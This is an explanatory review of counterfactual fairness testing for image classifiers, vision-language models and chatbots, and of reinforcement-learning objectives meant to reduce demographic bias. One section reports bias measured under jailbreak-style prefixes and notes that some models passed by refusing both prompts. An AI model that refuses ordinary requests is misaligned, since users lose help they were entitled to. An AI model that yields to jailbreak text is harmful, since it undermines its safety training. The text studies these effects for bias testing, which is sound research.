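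The researchers suspect that the services learned these associations from online pictures. In their image searches, 86% of the people shown for "nurse" were women and 92% of those shown for "businessperson" were men.

### Training on edited faces

In *Counterfactual Fairness for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022), Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes used edited faces to train as well as test a classifier that assigns one of seven expressions, such as happy or afraid, to a photograph. The edits lightened skin tone. The GANs of the time could not darken skin convincingly, and edits to age or gender often came out corrupted.

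The researchers compared three remedies. Augmentation and pairing work much as they do for toxicity filters, but with edited faces instead of swapped words. The third remedy adjusts the trained classifier's output by changing the decision in favour of the minority group when the probability of a label is close to 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Same label for original and copy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 65% | 30% |
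| Augmentation | 63% | 56% |
| Pairing | 69% | 61% |
| Correction afterwards | 68% | 42% |
| All three | 78% | 62% |

Pairing was the best single remedy, and the combination did slightly better on consistency and much better on accuracy. However, the starting figure of 30% doesn't fit the breakdown by sex, since 34% for men and 41% for women cannot average to 30%. It is also hard to believe that skin tone alone changed the classifier's output for well over half of the faces. The first classifier had never trained on generated images, so traces of the redrawing probably affected its output too. A control set of faces redrawn with their skin tone unchanged would have separated the two effects, but Cheong and colleagues do not report one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the network adapting to generated images.

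### Generated scenes and combinations of attributes

Text-to-image models can generate a whole scene from a caption, so a researcher can create altered images by changing words in the caption. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a large scale to study intersectional bias, which concerns combinations of attributes, such as being both Black and a woman. Its captions, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", covered 260 occupations and varied race, gender and physical characteristics two at a time.

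Even a small change to a caption can produce a completely different picture, so the researchers made the images in each set share part of the generator's internal attention pattern, which ties regions of the picture to words of the caption. They generated about 5.4 million images, then removed those that matched their captions badly, differed too much from the rest of their set, contained unsuitable content or did not show the intended attributes clearly. That left 170,832 image-text pairs, about 3% of the total. In a sample checked by hand, 97.5% of the race and gender images matched their captions.

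Howard and colleagues used the images to test vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. Each model ranked the images by how well they matched a neutral caption, such as "A construction worker". The researchers looked at the top 12 images because there are 12 combinations of race and gender, and an even result would include each combination once. The skew of a combination is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its share of the top 12 and its even share of 1/12. If six of the 12 images show Asian men, the skew for Asian men is ln 6, or about 1.8. A model's score for an occupation is the highest skew of any combination.

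All six models showed considerable skew. For "doctor", the widely used model CLIP retrieved slightly more women than men but no Black women, which a check on gender alone would have missed.

The researchers then trained three of the models further on the generated images. On occupations left out of this training, CLIP's average skew for race and gender fell from 1.02 to 0.77, so the most over-represented combination of race and gender went from about 2.8 times its even share to about 2.2 times. Skew fell less on two existing test sets of real photographs, from 0.269 to 0.219 on one and from 0.323 to 0.283 on the other. The training also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, from 59.3% to 55.4%.

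### A hypothesis test for chest X-rays

People can judge whether an edit to a face worked by looking at the image, but they cannot do the same when an X-ray is edited to change the patient's race, because human experts cannot predict race from a scan, although image models can. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) combines an image generator with a statistical test of whether a diagnostic classifier's output depends on race.

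The generator is a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. It draws an X-ray from a race a and a code z, and training makes the code as independent of race as possible, much as in Joo and Kärkkäinen's design. Let Ŷ be the classifier's prediction, g(a, z) its average prediction for images with race a and code z, and h(z) its average for that code across all races. The classifier is counterfactually invariant if

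E[Ŷ g(A, Z)] = E[Ŷ h(Z)].

The left side equals the average of g², and the right side equals the average of h². Their difference is the average of (g − h)², which is zero only if race makes no difference for any code. Suppose there is a single code and two equally common groups, and the classifier predicts 0.8 for one group and 0.6 for the other. Then h is 0.7, the left side is 0.50, and the right side is 0.49. A t-test determines whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

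Ma and colleagues applied the test to 100 classifiers on each of two large collections of X-rays. On one of the collections, many classifiers for enlarged hearts and for one type of lung abnormality were largely unaffected by race. These classifiers passed the new test, but nearly all of them failed tests based on demographic parity and on equal treatment of patients with the same true diagnosis.

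This is weaker support than it may appear, because the researchers had to assume that the codes capture everything relevant about an image to decide which classifiers were really unaffected by race, and the test relies on the same assumption. They acknowledge that nobody has adequately proved this assumption. A classifier can also pass because there are too few images to detect a small effect.

### Audits of current vision-language models

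People can now edit a photograph by describing the change in words. Editing seems to suit this work better than generating pictures from scratch. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that edited photographs were more useful for training fair classifiers because they keep more of the original. Some researchers have people check the edits. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) introduces two collections of face images checked this way, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF.

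Editing one feature can still change others, a problem called entanglement. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) gave six popular editors instructions about hair, accessories and pose. On average, the editors made 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as changing hair colour along with hairstyle. These changes were more common in images of men, especially dark-skinned men, and of older people. The study did not cover edits to race or sex, but if those edits also cause more unrequested changes for some groups, auditors could mistake uneven editing for bias in the classifier.

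Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, took more care than most to limit what the editing changed. They started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an image editor to redraw each face for ten combinations of race and gender, giving 480 images. Pixels changed about six times as much inside the face as outside it. Facial expression still changed in 12.1% of the images, but excluding these hardly affected the pattern of results on the question where expression seemed most likely to matter.

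The researchers showed the models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to have the higher income. In 79% of the pairings between groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one group more than 90% of the time, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. Models often chose white men and seldom chose Black women. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions, they tended to choose women. But the prompt had told the models to approximate how people judge others by appearance, including stereotypes. The answers therefore show that the models can reproduce stereotypes, but are weaker evidence of how they would treat a job applicant.

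In another task, which is closer to a real decision, the model acts as a hiring manager and recommends a salary based on a short biography and a portrait. Changing only the face changed the recommended salary. The salary gaps were widest for chief executives, and their size and direction varied with the model and the occupation.

These tasks have no correct salary to compare with. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with a known answer, working out where a photograph was taken. Its 9,541 images show people of seven apparent races inserted into 329 indoor and outdoor scenes from around the world. The correct location is the same whoever is in the foreground. Yet when the person's apparent race did not match the region, the share of guesses within 2,500 kilometres of the correct location fell by 16 to 47%, depending on the system. For some groups, a person who did match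 the region made the guesses more accurate.

The drop could have other causes, because the editor also altered the backgrounds somewhat and the inserted person hides part of the scene. Niccoli and colleagues tested both explanations by masking parts of the images and found that neither fully accounts for it.

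## How are generative models tested with swapped prompts?

Most chatbot replies can't be marked right or wrong, unlike a guess about where a photograph was taken. For example, "ECE" can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. When asked for five ECE projects, ChatGPT sometimes suggests classroom activities and sometimes circuits, even when the same person asks twice. If Mary gets classroom activities and John gets circuits, the difference may have nothing to do with their names.

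Replies to the same prompt vary because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler then draws one at random. The sampler adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. Image generators usually start from random noise, so they too produce a different image of a doctor each time they get the same prompt. A tester therefore has to compare two distributions of outputs, one for each prompt in a counterfactual pair.

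Two replies can also differ in wording and be equally good. Demir and colleagues allow for this with a function H that extracts what matters from a reply Y, such as its recommendations, assumptions and tone. For two prompts x and x′ that differ only in the attribute, they require

P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′)

for every possible h. They concede that H has no general form for open text. Every test of a generative model needs some substitute for it, and the choice of substitute can change the result completely.

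### Yes-or-no decisions

The simplest substitute is to let the model answer only yes or no. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) built such a test, DiscrimEval, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model invent situations in which someone decides about another person, such as whether to grant a visa, a loan or an organ transplant. A "yes" always favors the person concerned. They kept 70 of the 96 situations, dropping, for instance, those about children, because inserting different ages could have produced "a 90-year-old child". Combining nine ages, three genders and five races in each of the 70 situations gave 9,450 prompts. A second version still states the age but replaces race and gender with a name, such as Jalen Washington.

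This design needs no repeated sampling, because the researchers could read the probability of "yes" directly from the model. They divided it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" to get p, then converted p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is its average difference in log odds from the baseline, a white man aged 60. A score of 1 corresponds to a rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.95 to 0.98. These changes are equal in log odds, so the test can detect a preference even when the model approves nearly everyone.

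Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. When names replaced the stated attributes, the advantage by race and gender was much smaller, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. Real applications contain a name more often than a statement of race, so the smaller effect is probably more realistic. But a name is a weaker signal, and the model may not have linked every name to the intended group.

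Writing the prompt in emotional language increased the scores and formatting it as a formal bulleted list reduced them, but neither changed their direction. Adding a sentence that discrimination is illegal, or that the model should ignore demographic details, cut the average score to about 0.15. The decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model was still distinguishing between people.

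Basu and Chakraborty, in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 more recent models 3,000 short cases from ten high-stakes fields. Besides swapping names and races, they swapped credentials and framed the same facts positively or negatively. They measured an average bias of 5.8% for credentials and 5.0% for framing. Credential and framing swaps are a useful comparison for race swaps, because a model that changes its decision after a race swap may also do so after many other irrelevant changes.

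Yes-or-no tests leave out most of what people use chatbots for. Demir and colleagues point out that these tests cannot detect differences that appear only in free text, such as a patronising tone. Citing Lum and colleagues (2025), they add that results from forced choices may not carry over to open-ended replies. Two medical studies illustrate how far results can diverge. In one, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of patients that followed racial and gender stereotypes. In the other, clinicians showed no more racial or gender bias in their decisions after getting help from ChatGPT than before. The studies differ in more than the form of the output, but a developer who ran only one would have had a poor idea of the other's result.

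### Names in a chatbot

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used real conversations to study whether ChatGPT's open-ended replies treat users differently depending on their names. Most earlier work concerned people whom a system judges, such as job applicants. But the researchers note that people may use a chatbot more often to write their own résumé than to screen other people's.

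ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory of an earlier chat or from a profile the user writes, which accompanies every conversation. At the time of the study, it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message of a real chat and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They did not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply could have led the user to write something else next.

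The study used about 1.1 million prompts, sorted into 66 common tasks such as writing a story or creating a résumé. These tasks cover roughly a third of what users ask for. For each prompt, the study drew two names from each group, which gave four pairs of replies to compare.

#### A model as judge

There were too many replies for people to read, and the chats were private, so another language model, GPT-4o, compared the replies. At first the researchers told it which reply had gone to a woman and which to a man. It then called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. They solved this by hiding the labels. GPT-4o saw the prompt and both replies, and chose whether it would be a harmful stereotype to give the first reply to a woman and the second to a man, to do the reverse, or neither. It judged each pair twice, once in each order.

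Even a perfect judge would find some pairs of answers that match a stereotype by chance. Suppose ChatGPT answers the ECE question with education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, which matches the stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse happens. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 here.

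If women got the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%, the stereotype would appear in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and its reverse in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net rate is 20%, the difference between 60% and 40%. In general, if the two groups get the stereotyped answer with probabilities p and q, the net rate is p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q. Subtracting the reverse rate removes chance differences and leaves the effect of the name.

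#### What the names changed

Across a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below about 0.1%. It was highest in open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The five newer models stayed below 1% on every task, though all six models are now old. In GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as stereotypes, so chance explains little of what the judge found. Models tested before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, showed biases roughly 3 to 12 times as large.

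Even a rate of one in a thousand, which is easy to overlook in a single chat, could affect many people because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. In GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from the profile. Testing only one source would therefore have over- or underestimated the rate for users whose names came from the other.

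The judge's ratings of the replies' accuracy, clarity and other measures of quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. The judge generally detected fewer harmful stereotypes by race than by gender. To check the judge, the researchers asked people to rate a sample of the same pairs. The table gives the correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement.

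| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 |
| Asian and white | 0.75 |
| Black and white | 0.67 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 |

The results for gender are therefore much better supported than those for race, especially for Hispanic names. The judge's ratings could also be far too confident. In one case, it rated one of two grammar corrections as using simpler language with complete confidence, while slightly more than half of the human raters leaned towards the other. Judges from two other companies did not agree substantially better with human raters.

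Demir and colleagues object that the judge checks every task for harmful stereotypes in the same way, without first determining whether a difference would be justified. Racial stereotypes were more common in some tasks, including restaurant recommendations, where ChatGPT might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users might welcome that and others might find it insulting. The test also keeps the user's message fixed, so it misses bias arising from differences in how groups write or what they ask about.

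### Measuring similarity

A tester can compute how similar two replies are instead of asking a judge about stereotypes. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that uses this approach and borrows from software testing. Each test case records the prompt's purpose, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and how similar two replies must be to pass.

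Parziale and colleagues took 1,508 pairs of stereotyped sentences from an existing collection and reduced each pair to a topic, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men. A language model then wrote pairs of prompts about each topic that differed only in the group. The researchers stopped at 12 pairs of prompts for each stereotype and type of request because further prompts added hardly any new vocabulary.

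They set the pass mark at a similarity of 0.9 and tried three ways of computing similarity on 10,858 pairs of prompts. One was latent semantic analysis, which compares texts based on which words tend to occur together. Another compared embeddings from BERT, an early language model.

| Model | Failed, latent semantic analysis | Failed, BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | at most 6% |
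| Mistral 7B | 89% | under 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | under 10% |

The formula used to compare replies determines whether the same model counts as fair or unfair in most cases. Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most failures. But they acknowledge that two replies can differ and both be appropriate, so flagging more pairs doesn't necessarily mean finding more unfairness. They leave the final judgement to a human tester.

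The CAFFE failure rates have no baseline for how much replies vary when the prompt stays the same. If two replies to the same prompt also fall below 0.9, a failure on a counterfactual pair isn't evidence that the group made a difference. The subtraction in the ChatGPT study solves this problem for stereotypes. Many of the CAFFE prompts are also asymmetric counterfactuals. One asks how emotional sensitivity affects "the lived experiences of gay men", and a good answer would be different for straight men.

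Similar doubts apply to CAFFE's comparison with METAL, an earlier test. On toxicity detection with Llama 2, the failure rate was 94% under CAFFE and about 32% under METAL. The higher rate could mean that CAFFE is more sensitive to unfair behaviour, as Parziale and colleagues conclude, or that it is more sensitive to harmless variation.

Sentiment scores have a different weakness. A tester can score how positive the replies are for each group and compare the averages, but Demir and colleagues note that this mixes the model's bias with the name's effect on the score. If the scoring program rates a sentence about Jamal as less positive than the same sentence about John, the comparison will show a bias even when the replies differ only in the name.

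### How many samples are enough?

Any measure based on a finite number of replies has some uncertainty. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies it by giving a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a model responds without bias to a set of counterfactual prompts drawn at random from a specified distribution.

In one experiment, each set contained two prompts asking the model to complete a sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. The researchers put the same randomly drawn text before both prompts and collected the replies. A program then compared how the two replies portrayed each gender and marked the pair as biased or unbiased. After 50 draws, the researchers used the number of unbiased pairs to calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased pair.

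A model may still produce biased pairs even if a test finds none. If all n tested pairs are unbiased, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unbiased pairs runs from 0.025^(1/n) to 1. For n = 50, the lower limit is about 0.93, so the true rate of biased pairs could still be about 7%. A tester would need about 370 pairs, all unbiased, to raise the lower limit to 0.99.

The added text was either a random string of tokens or a variation on known jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a model ignore its safety training. The limits in the table are averages over 250 sets of prompts.

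| Model | Unbiased, no added text | Limits, random text | Limits, jailbreak variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 |

Mistral 7B had a perfect score on the plain prompts, so a test using only those would have ranked it first, but it had the worst result under attack. This weakness matters more for a public chatbot, where users may try to provoke it, than for a system whose operator writes all the prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models.

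"Certify" overstates what the method shows, because the limits account only for sampling error and not for mistakes by the program that detects bias. That program agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases. Some models also passed by refusing both prompts, which treats the two groups alike but leaves users without the completed sentence they wanted.

### What would this answer have been?

All of these tests measure what a model tends to do. A user may instead want to know what ChatGPT would have told them in a particular reply if they had a man's name. Answering that requires holding the background factors fixed, as in Bob's case. For a language model, these factors include the random draws that produced the reply.

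Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, proposed to record those draws and replay them. They replace the sampler with an equation. Let D(t) be the probability that the model gives to token t. The sampler draws a random number U(t) for each token from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

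log D(t) + U(t).

This selects each token with exactly its assigned probability, so the output looks the same as an ordinary sampler's. To compute a counterfactual, the program changes a word and generates the rest of the text with the same U values.

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the sampler picks A. After the swap, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A fresh draw would pick B 30% of the time, but if the sampler reuses the old random numbers, it will always pick A again because A has become more likely relative to B. The counterfactual text therefore stays close to the original unless the swap makes other tokens more likely relative to the ones first picked.

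Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story by Llama 3 8B about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. When they changed her name to Maeve and reused the same random numbers, the story began with the same words but then diverged. Lyra loses her crew's love and ends up alone, while Maeve wishes for her lost sweetheart and gets him back. Because the random numbers were the same, the name change must have caused the first difference. Later differences are harder to interpret because each random number is tied to a position in the text, and once the stories diverge, the same position no longer holds the same part of a sentence.

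They also had the model invent census records and then changed each person's sex. For most of the fictional men, income stayed the same or fell when they became women, and for most of the women it stayed the same or rose when they became men. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing them would have missed this effect.

As in the 2017 definition, a person's occupation can change here along with their sex. But the causal order is the order in which the model writes the record. The model writes income before education, so a change in education can never alter a person's income.

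#### The case for a fresh run

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that all this machinery is unnecessary. To find out what a model might have answered to another prompt, just give it the other prompt. Each reply is one possible counterfactual, and the distribution of counterfactual replies is the ordinary distribution for the new prompt:

P*(Y* = y* | Y = y, X = x, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*).

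The asterisks mark what would have happened, and the reply y that the model actually gave has dropped out on the right.

Beckers argues that a language model is meant to be a set of probabilities, and that the way a computer imitates randomness is not part of it. If the exact draws counted, and a sampler took its random numbers from the clock, the reply a man would have received could depend on the day the question was asked. In a model with real chance, we can learn from the actual reply only how chance turned out under the actual prompt. Every token of the reply depends on the whole prompt, so nothing from the old draws carries over once the prompt changes.

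Many samplers also produce the same probabilities. In one, the random numbers that give a woman a yes also give a man a yes, while in another they give him a no. Nobody can tell from the results which sampler was used, as with the coin toss in the examination example, but here a programmer chooses the sampler.

Beckers shows that the Gumbel sampler involves such a choice. Suppose a model has three possible replies, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and gives the second. Under the swapped prompt, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A fresh run gives the first reply 40% of the time and the third 60%. Replaying the original run's random numbers changes these figures to 35% and 65%, although nothing about the actual reply favours the third over the first. For testers who want the new reply to stay close to the original, Beckers proposes imposing this directly, by ruling out any other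 reply whose probability changed by no larger a factor than the actual reply's.

Beckers's argument seems right for auditors. Whether a chatbot treats two groups differently depends on its output probabilities, which an auditor can estimate from fresh runs of any commercial model, without access to the sampler. Fresh runs work best when there are few possible answers, since nobody can estimate the probability of every possible story. Replaying the random numbers is more useful to a developer who controls the sampler and wants to find the first word that changes when the name is swapped.

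## How can a generative model be trained to ignore a protected attribute, and when should it not?

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is trained on human preferences to predict which of two answers people would choose. Demir and colleagues found that this method made a small chatbot more helpful but also made its answers depend more on the user's race and sex. They then tried four changes to the method, each meant to make the chatbot treat both prompts in a counterfactual pair alike.

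Asymmetric counterfactuals, such as requests for notable female and notable male filmmakers, need different answers, so a developer must decide which pairs to train on.

### Scores within one prompt

Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The training data for a reward model consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻. Training minimises

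−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in scores into the probability that people prefer y⁺. Only the difference matters. If the reward model added 5 to every score for one prompt, this loss would stay the same. A score of 7 for one prompt and 4 for another therefore does not mean that the first answer is better.

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Demir and colleagues used, needs no common scale. It samples several answers to each prompt (16 in this study) and standardises their scores:

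zᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

Here r̄ is the mean score for that prompt and s is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive z more likely and answers with a negative z less likely.

Suppose three answers to a woman score 1, 2 and 3, and three answers to a man with the same question score 5, 6 and 7. Standardising each set separately turns both into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Even if the man's answers really are better, training provides no signal to close the gap, because each standardised score is relative only to the other scores for the same prompt.

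Standardising removes a bias that adds the same amount to the reward for every answer to a man. But the reward model might also score warm reassurance higher when the prompt mentions a woman, and a plain list of steps higher when it mentions a man. This changes the ranking of the answers within each prompt, so the chatbot learns to answer men and women differently.

### The reward model's own preferences

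Demir and colleagues checked their reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for preferences of this kind. They took answers that contained no words for race or sex and compared the scores each one received under the two prompts of a pair. Because the answer was the same, any difference in score came from the prompt.

| Advantage of the white or male prompt | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.243 | 0.236 |
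| Answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Share of answers scoring higher under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |

If two answers to the same prompt differed in score by 0.24, there would be a 56% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one, so the shift is small. A constant advantage for white and male prompts also cancels when GRPO standardises the scores.

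The difference between the second and third rows does not cancel. Answers gained more from the white prompt when the model had written them for a white user, and the same pattern held for sex. Half of that difference, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for sex, is a bonus for answers under the prompt they were written for. Reinforcement learning can increase this bonus by tailoring answers more strongly to the user's group.

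Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects with a cruder test in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models on public preference data, then put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers. One reward model, trained on votes from a legal advice forum, scored the "I am a woman." version higher about 90% of the time. It normally picked the better of two answers 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman."

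The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on forum posts favoured women over men and usually favoured Black speakers over white ones. Those trained on Anthropic's collection of machine-written answers tended to prefer answers with no added sentence, and to prefer "I am white" to "I am black". The underlying language models had different preferences at first, but these became similar after training on the same forum data, so Kumar and colleagues attribute most of the bias to the data.

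This may be why Skywork leans the other way, towards men, but the two tests also measure different things. A sentence at the start of an answer describes the person giving advice, while a word in the prompt usually describes the person asking for it or the person the question is about.

Kumar and colleagues augmented the training data by making three copies of each example with randomly chosen opening sentences and keeping the original preference. The sentences then had much less effect on the reward model's accuracy, and the model remained about as good at ordinary comparisons. Training with sentences about race also somewhat reduced the effect of sentences about sex, and vice versa.

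### Four training objectives

Demir and colleagues left the reward model as it was and changed how the chatbot learns from it. Below, x is a prompt that mentions a woman, and x′ is the same prompt with a man in her place.

#### Response matching

The most direct approach is to make the model continue a text in the same way under either prompt. Let q_t be its probabilities for the next token under x, given the answer so far, and q′_t its probabilities under x′ given the same text. The new loss is

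L + λ E[(1/|y|) Σ D(q_t, q′_t)]

where L is the ordinary GRPO loss, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The weight λ was 0.1. This resembles the logit pairing that Garg and colleagues used for toxicity filters, but it applies to every token of an answer.

The rule is too strict, because it penalises the model for writing "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

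#### Reward symmetrization

Comparing scores instead of words solves this problem. A short program, τ, swaps the words for sex or race in an answer. It turns "She can call her doctor tomorrow" into "He can call his doctor tomorrow" and leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" alone, but it cannot change names. The reward model scores the original answer under its own prompt and the swapped answer under the other prompt, and training uses the average:

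½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

An answer that scores well only when the prompt mentions a woman now loses credit. But the average does not penalise the difference between the two scores, so an answer that scores 10 and 2 (an average of 6) still beats one that scores 5 under both prompts. The method also never compares the answers the model writes for the woman with those it writes for the man.

#### Reward expectation matching

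The third objective makes that comparison. Let μ be the average score of the model's answers to x, and μ′ the average score of its answers to x′. Training tries to reduce

½(μ − μ′)²

by adjusting the reward for each answer. For answer i to prompt x, the adjusted reward is

zᵢ − α(m − m′)(rᵢ − m)

where m is the average score of the other answers to x, m′ is the average score of the answers to x′, and α sets the strength of the correction. Leaving answer i out of m prevents its own score from biasing the estimate of the gap.

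Suppose α = 0.1, as in the experiments, and the woman's answers average 6 while the man's average 4. An answer to the woman that scores 8 loses 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and one that scores 4 gains 0.4. For the man the sign is reversed, so his better answers get extra reward. The method therefore equalises scores partly by discouraging good answers to the group that was doing better, although the ordinary reward zᵢ is still higher for better answers to either group.

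This objective has a new fault, which is that μ and μ′ come from different prompts and have no common scale. Skywork scored identical answers about 0.24 higher under the male prompt. If the model gave men and women the same answers, the objective would still measure a gap of about 0.24 and push down the quality of the men's answers.

#### Scoring both sets under the same prompt

The last objective, transformed reward expectation matching, removes that offset. Under the woman's prompt, the reward model scores the answers written for her and also the answers written for the man, after τ has changed "he" to "she". It then does the reverse under the man's prompt. The loss is

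½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where y stands for answers written for x, and y′ for answers written for x′.

If men and women get identical answers, the two scores might both be 5.00 in the first bracket and both be 5.24 in the second, so the loss is zero. If the model tailors its answers, each set scores higher under its own prompt, and both brackets become positive. The loss therefore targets the preference that ordinary training amplifies.

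Equal average scores still do not guarantee equal content. A patronising answer and a respectful one could get the same score, and this objective would not distinguish between them.

### What the training changed

Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to a person, to minimize its bias. They then trained five versions of this model for 1,000 steps each, one with ordinary GRPO and one with each of the four objectives.

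The dataset contained 2,582 counterfactual pairs, 1,636 comparing Black and white people and 946 comparing women and men. It covered no other groups or attributes. The main experiment used only the 1,737 pairs in which the attribute was supposed to make no difference, and tested each model on pairs excluded from its training data.

Three other language models rated the open-ended answers on whether the advice would be the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same level of ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether the answer avoided unrequested comments about the person's group.

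Ordinary training produced the lowest ratings on all four questions and the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions from Tamkin and colleagues. The transformed objective had the highest overall rating. On prompts that don't mention a person, all four objectives reached about the same reward as ordinary training, so they reduced general quality very little.

One prompt asked how to help a grandmother find a plan under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. After ordinary training, the model gave general advice for a white grandmother, but for a Black grandmother it recommended "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and a search for Black Medicare advisers. The judges scored this pair of answers 47 out of 100. After training with the transformed objective, the model gave general advice for both grandmothers, and the pair scored 95.

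The other objectives failed in ways that reflect their design. With reward symmetrization, the model gave a man who asked about mortgages a plain comparison of fixed and variable rates, but also told a woman who asked the same question that women often prefer fixed rates and that career interruptions make those rates safer for them. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts, so averaging the scores does not discourage it.

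Response matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked what a female change management executive does, the model added duties, such as promoting gender inclusion, that were missing from the male version. The token probabilities for this pair were nearly identical when the preceding text was the same. But once the model samples a different word in one answer, the preceding text differs, and small differences can build up.

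The starting model treated groups evenly but was unhelpful, and no objective restored that even treatment. Every method that made the model more helpful also widened its DiscrimEval gap, though less than ordinary training did. Even with the transformed objective, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher under that group's prompt than answers written for the other group.

Demir and colleagues' experiment shows that reinforcement learning can add bias, not that it usually does. They started with a model prepared to be nearly free of bias, then rewarded only outputs that Skywork scored highly. Eloundou and colleagues studied ChatGPT models, which had very different starting points, and found less bias after reinforcement learning than before it. This difference may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict.

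The ratings are also somewhat noisy. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine the other version of the prompt. Judges gave the starting model's answers identical ratings 81% of the time, but most of those ratings were near the top of the scale, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. The comparison may also slightly favour the transformed objective, because the researchers chose α partly for the rating it gave that objective.

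Multiple-choice tests could be even more misleading. On BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the model with ordinary training looked less biased than the starting model, even though its open-ended answers had become worse on every rating.

### Constraining the reward model or steering the network

A developer could try to correct the reward model before using it. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models under a fairness constraint. The average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred must be similar across groups. If the average is 0.8 for women and 0.7 for men, the violation is 0.1. Training adds a penalty for violations and adjusts the penalty's weight as it proceeds.

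They offer three versions of the constraint, based on demographic parity, equalized odds and what they call counterfactual fairness. The third requires similar averages for men and women within each level of another attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age. This is really a conditional form of demographic parity, since it involves no attribute swap or causal model.

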